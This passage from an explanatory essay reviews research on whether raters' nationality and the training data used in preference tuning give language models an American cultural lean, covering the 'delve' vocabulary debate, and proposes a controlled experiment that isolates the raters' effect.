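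The results for languages were better. On a reading test in nine languages, later training improved most results and significantly worsened none. On a second test, which required finding an answer in a passage, two of the chat models improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues trace this to the fine-tuning data. About 13% of the examples for Tülu, one of the models that improved, were not in English, although its developers intended it to be an English model. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Bengali results on the second test fell for every chat model, and Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million.

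For opinions, the researchers used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how much closer Llama 2's answers were to American opinion than to opinion elsewhere, in percentage points of similarity.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chat model was closer to American opinion. The other models shifted similarly, but their closeness to Germany and Australia relative to the United States didn't change significantly. These shifts are small, and chat models also tend to put most of their probability on one option, which can change a similarity score even if the most likely answer stays the same.

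The researchers also examined the reward model behind Starling, one of the chat models. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag, and filled in the answers with 181 countries. On average, the reward model rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. For the 19 countries that Gallup asked Americans about in both 2017 and 2023, the model's ranking correlated strongly with Americans' ranking (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023).

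But Starling didn't end up with this ranking. Its preferences among countries resembled those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues think such questions rarely came up in preference tuning, so the reward model had little chance to influence Starling's answers. A biased reward model is therefore a reason to test the final model, but it doesn't prove that the final model is biased.

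The study provides little evidence about human raters. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's judgements, and only Llama 2 Chat learned from human feedback. Meta hadn't released the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference tuning, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the raters from that of the example answers. They also used finished models that differed in several ways at once, and they acknowledge that they couldn't test the effect of any single change.

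### Pretraining, examples, principles and AI judges

Pretraining is one of several things besides raters that can make a model lean towards one culture. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which even models built for Arabic favoured Western names and contexts when tested in Arabic, and traces this to the training text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that American values persist in Chinese models. This suggests that a developer's location doesn't determine a model's values, though outsiders don't know who rated those models' answers.

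The example answers used in training also affect the views a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment than Ryan and colleagues by training the models themselves. They trained the same base models on different sets of examples, then asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With another set, Alpaca, the neutral share rose by one point and support for immigration rose by 15.

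Preference tuning on a popular dataset usually changed the models' positions less. One algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues overstate a little when they call the changes minimal. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed almost the same values. When they made pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference tuning could change the model's positions. This result and the Meta team's experiment both suggest that new raters make little difference if the answers are too alike.

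There is little evidence on the effect of written policy. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned from principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, yet its answers were still closest to those of Americans and people in similar countries. The principles may have reduced this lean or had no effect, but nobody tested a version without them.

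In the same study, most of the model's human feedback came from North Americans, but the amount of training on that feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This counts against the idea that American raters caused most of the lean in its survey answers. It doesn't show how feedback from raters in other countries would have affected those answers.

Starling's reward model learned its American-looking ranking of countries from GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so an AI judge may pass on the tastes of raters who worked on an earlier model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, whatever preference data they learned from. Comparing two reward models therefore can't isolate the effect of their raters if the models were also built on different language models.

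In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali and colleagues came closest to changing only the raters, but they grouped them by gender, politics and ethnicity, not by country.

Even training a model for one country can fail to bring its answers closer to those of people there. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' answers about happiness with survey answers from groups within each country. Training for Germany improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons within Germany, and training for Mexico improved it in 18 of 48 within Mexico.

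### Did raters teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

The best-known claim about raters' influence is that they shaped ChatGPT's vocabulary. "Delve" and its other forms appeared about once per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and about 28 times per million in early 2024, after ChatGPT had become popular. The journalist Alex Hern suggested that such words were common in the English of African raters, particularly Nigerians, and that ChatGPT had learned them from these raters.

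Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for this pattern in a collection of texts from many varieties of English. They found that the 21 words they studied were not especially common in any variety. This is evidence against the theory, but only weak evidence in the case of "delve". Most varieties had only about a million words of text, which would contain "delve" about once at the 2020 rate. That is too little text to show whether Nigerians use the word two or three times as often as other people.

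They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. When "delve" was in the first sentence, people chose the version without it about 58% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI. For the other abstracts, they had no clear preference.

A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared a Llama base model with the version trained to follow instructions. Use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 times per million words in the base model to 51 in the instruction-trained version. The researchers then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of abstracts. After exclusions for inattention, participants chose the abstract with more of the words the instruction-trained model favoured 52.4% of the time.

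A small preference like this could matter. It corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476) = 0.096. With the weak penalty from the earlier grief example (β = 0.1), a model that had chosen each version half the time would choose the wordier one 72% of the time after training.

But the evidence for the preference is weak. The test that found it significant treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. The researchers' other analysis, which accounts for differences between people and between abstracts, estimates the share at 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. They report this result as highly significant, but they tested whether the share differs from zero, not from 50%.

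The study also had no participants from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that African raters like these words more than others do. It didn't test "delve" either, because the researchers had removed every abstract containing it. Juzek and Ward leave open whether region, age or hurried work explains the preference. Later training probably made such words more common, but nobody has shown that raters' regional English was the reason.

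### A test that isolates the raters

To measure what a broader pool of raters adds, a developer needs to train at least two models that differ only in their raters. The models should start from the same supervised fine-tuned model and use the same prompts, answers for raters to compare, instructions, aggregation rule and training settings.

Suppose the narrow pool has 1,000 raters from the United States and Britain, and the broad pool has 100 from each of ten countries, including those two. Each rater labels the same number of items, so both models are trained on the same number of labels from the same number of people. The developer should also check that raters in both pools are about equally likely to give the same answer when they see an item again. A first run entirely in English would keep language constant but exclude most people in some countries. A second run could use local languages.

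Before training, the developer should compare the two sets of labels. If the pools prefer different answers on only 5% of the items, the models will learn nearly the same thing, and finding no difference between them would provide little evidence about the value of diverse raters. In that case, the developer would first need to give the items more varied answers. The developer should also train each model several times with different random seeds, since two models trained on identical labels can still differ.

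Whole countries must stay out of both pools, and out of every decision about how to train the models. Holding out a few individuals from each country isn't enough, because the model will have learned from other people in the same country. Holding out Canada while training on Americans is also too easy a test, because the two countries are so similar. It would be better to leave out entire regions, such as West Africa or the Arab countries, and repeat the experiment with different regions left out.

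People in the held-out countries then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and say whether each answer is acceptable. If they prefer the broad pool's model 55% of the time, a developer needs about 1,060 independent comparisons in each country for a margin of error of three percentage points. AI judges can't replace these people. When Occhipinti and colleagues had models judge politeness using demographic profiles, only 5 of the 11 profiles shifted the ratings in the direction that the real group differs from the average.

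Researchers should also run the tests of dialects, local safety and survey opinion on the same models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) has a useful design for the survey questions. It uses English for Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, so researchers can compare countries that share a language. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such tests in advance, which would stop a developer from choosing the countries or wordings that give the most flattering result.

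The developer should report the result for the worst-served group next to the average. Suppose the narrow pool's model satisfies 72% of people on average but only 50% in the worst-served country, while the broad pool's model satisfies 71% on average and 62% in the worst-served country. A developer who compared only the averages would favour the narrow pool.

When several countries' satisfaction rates are noisy estimates, the lowest is usually too low. If ten countries all had a true satisfaction rate of 60% and 100 people from each took part, the lowest measured rate would average about 52.5% by chance alone. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of the participants to find the worst-served country and the other half to measure satisfaction there.

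If the broad pool's model does better in the held-out countries, diverse feedback helps even people whose countries supplied no raters. If it does better only in the countries that supplied raters, the developer will need to recruit raters in each country it wants to serve. If it does no better anywhere, even though the two pools chose different answers, the developer could repeat the experiment with the same raters, changing the starting model, the example answers, the written principles or the AI judge one at a time.
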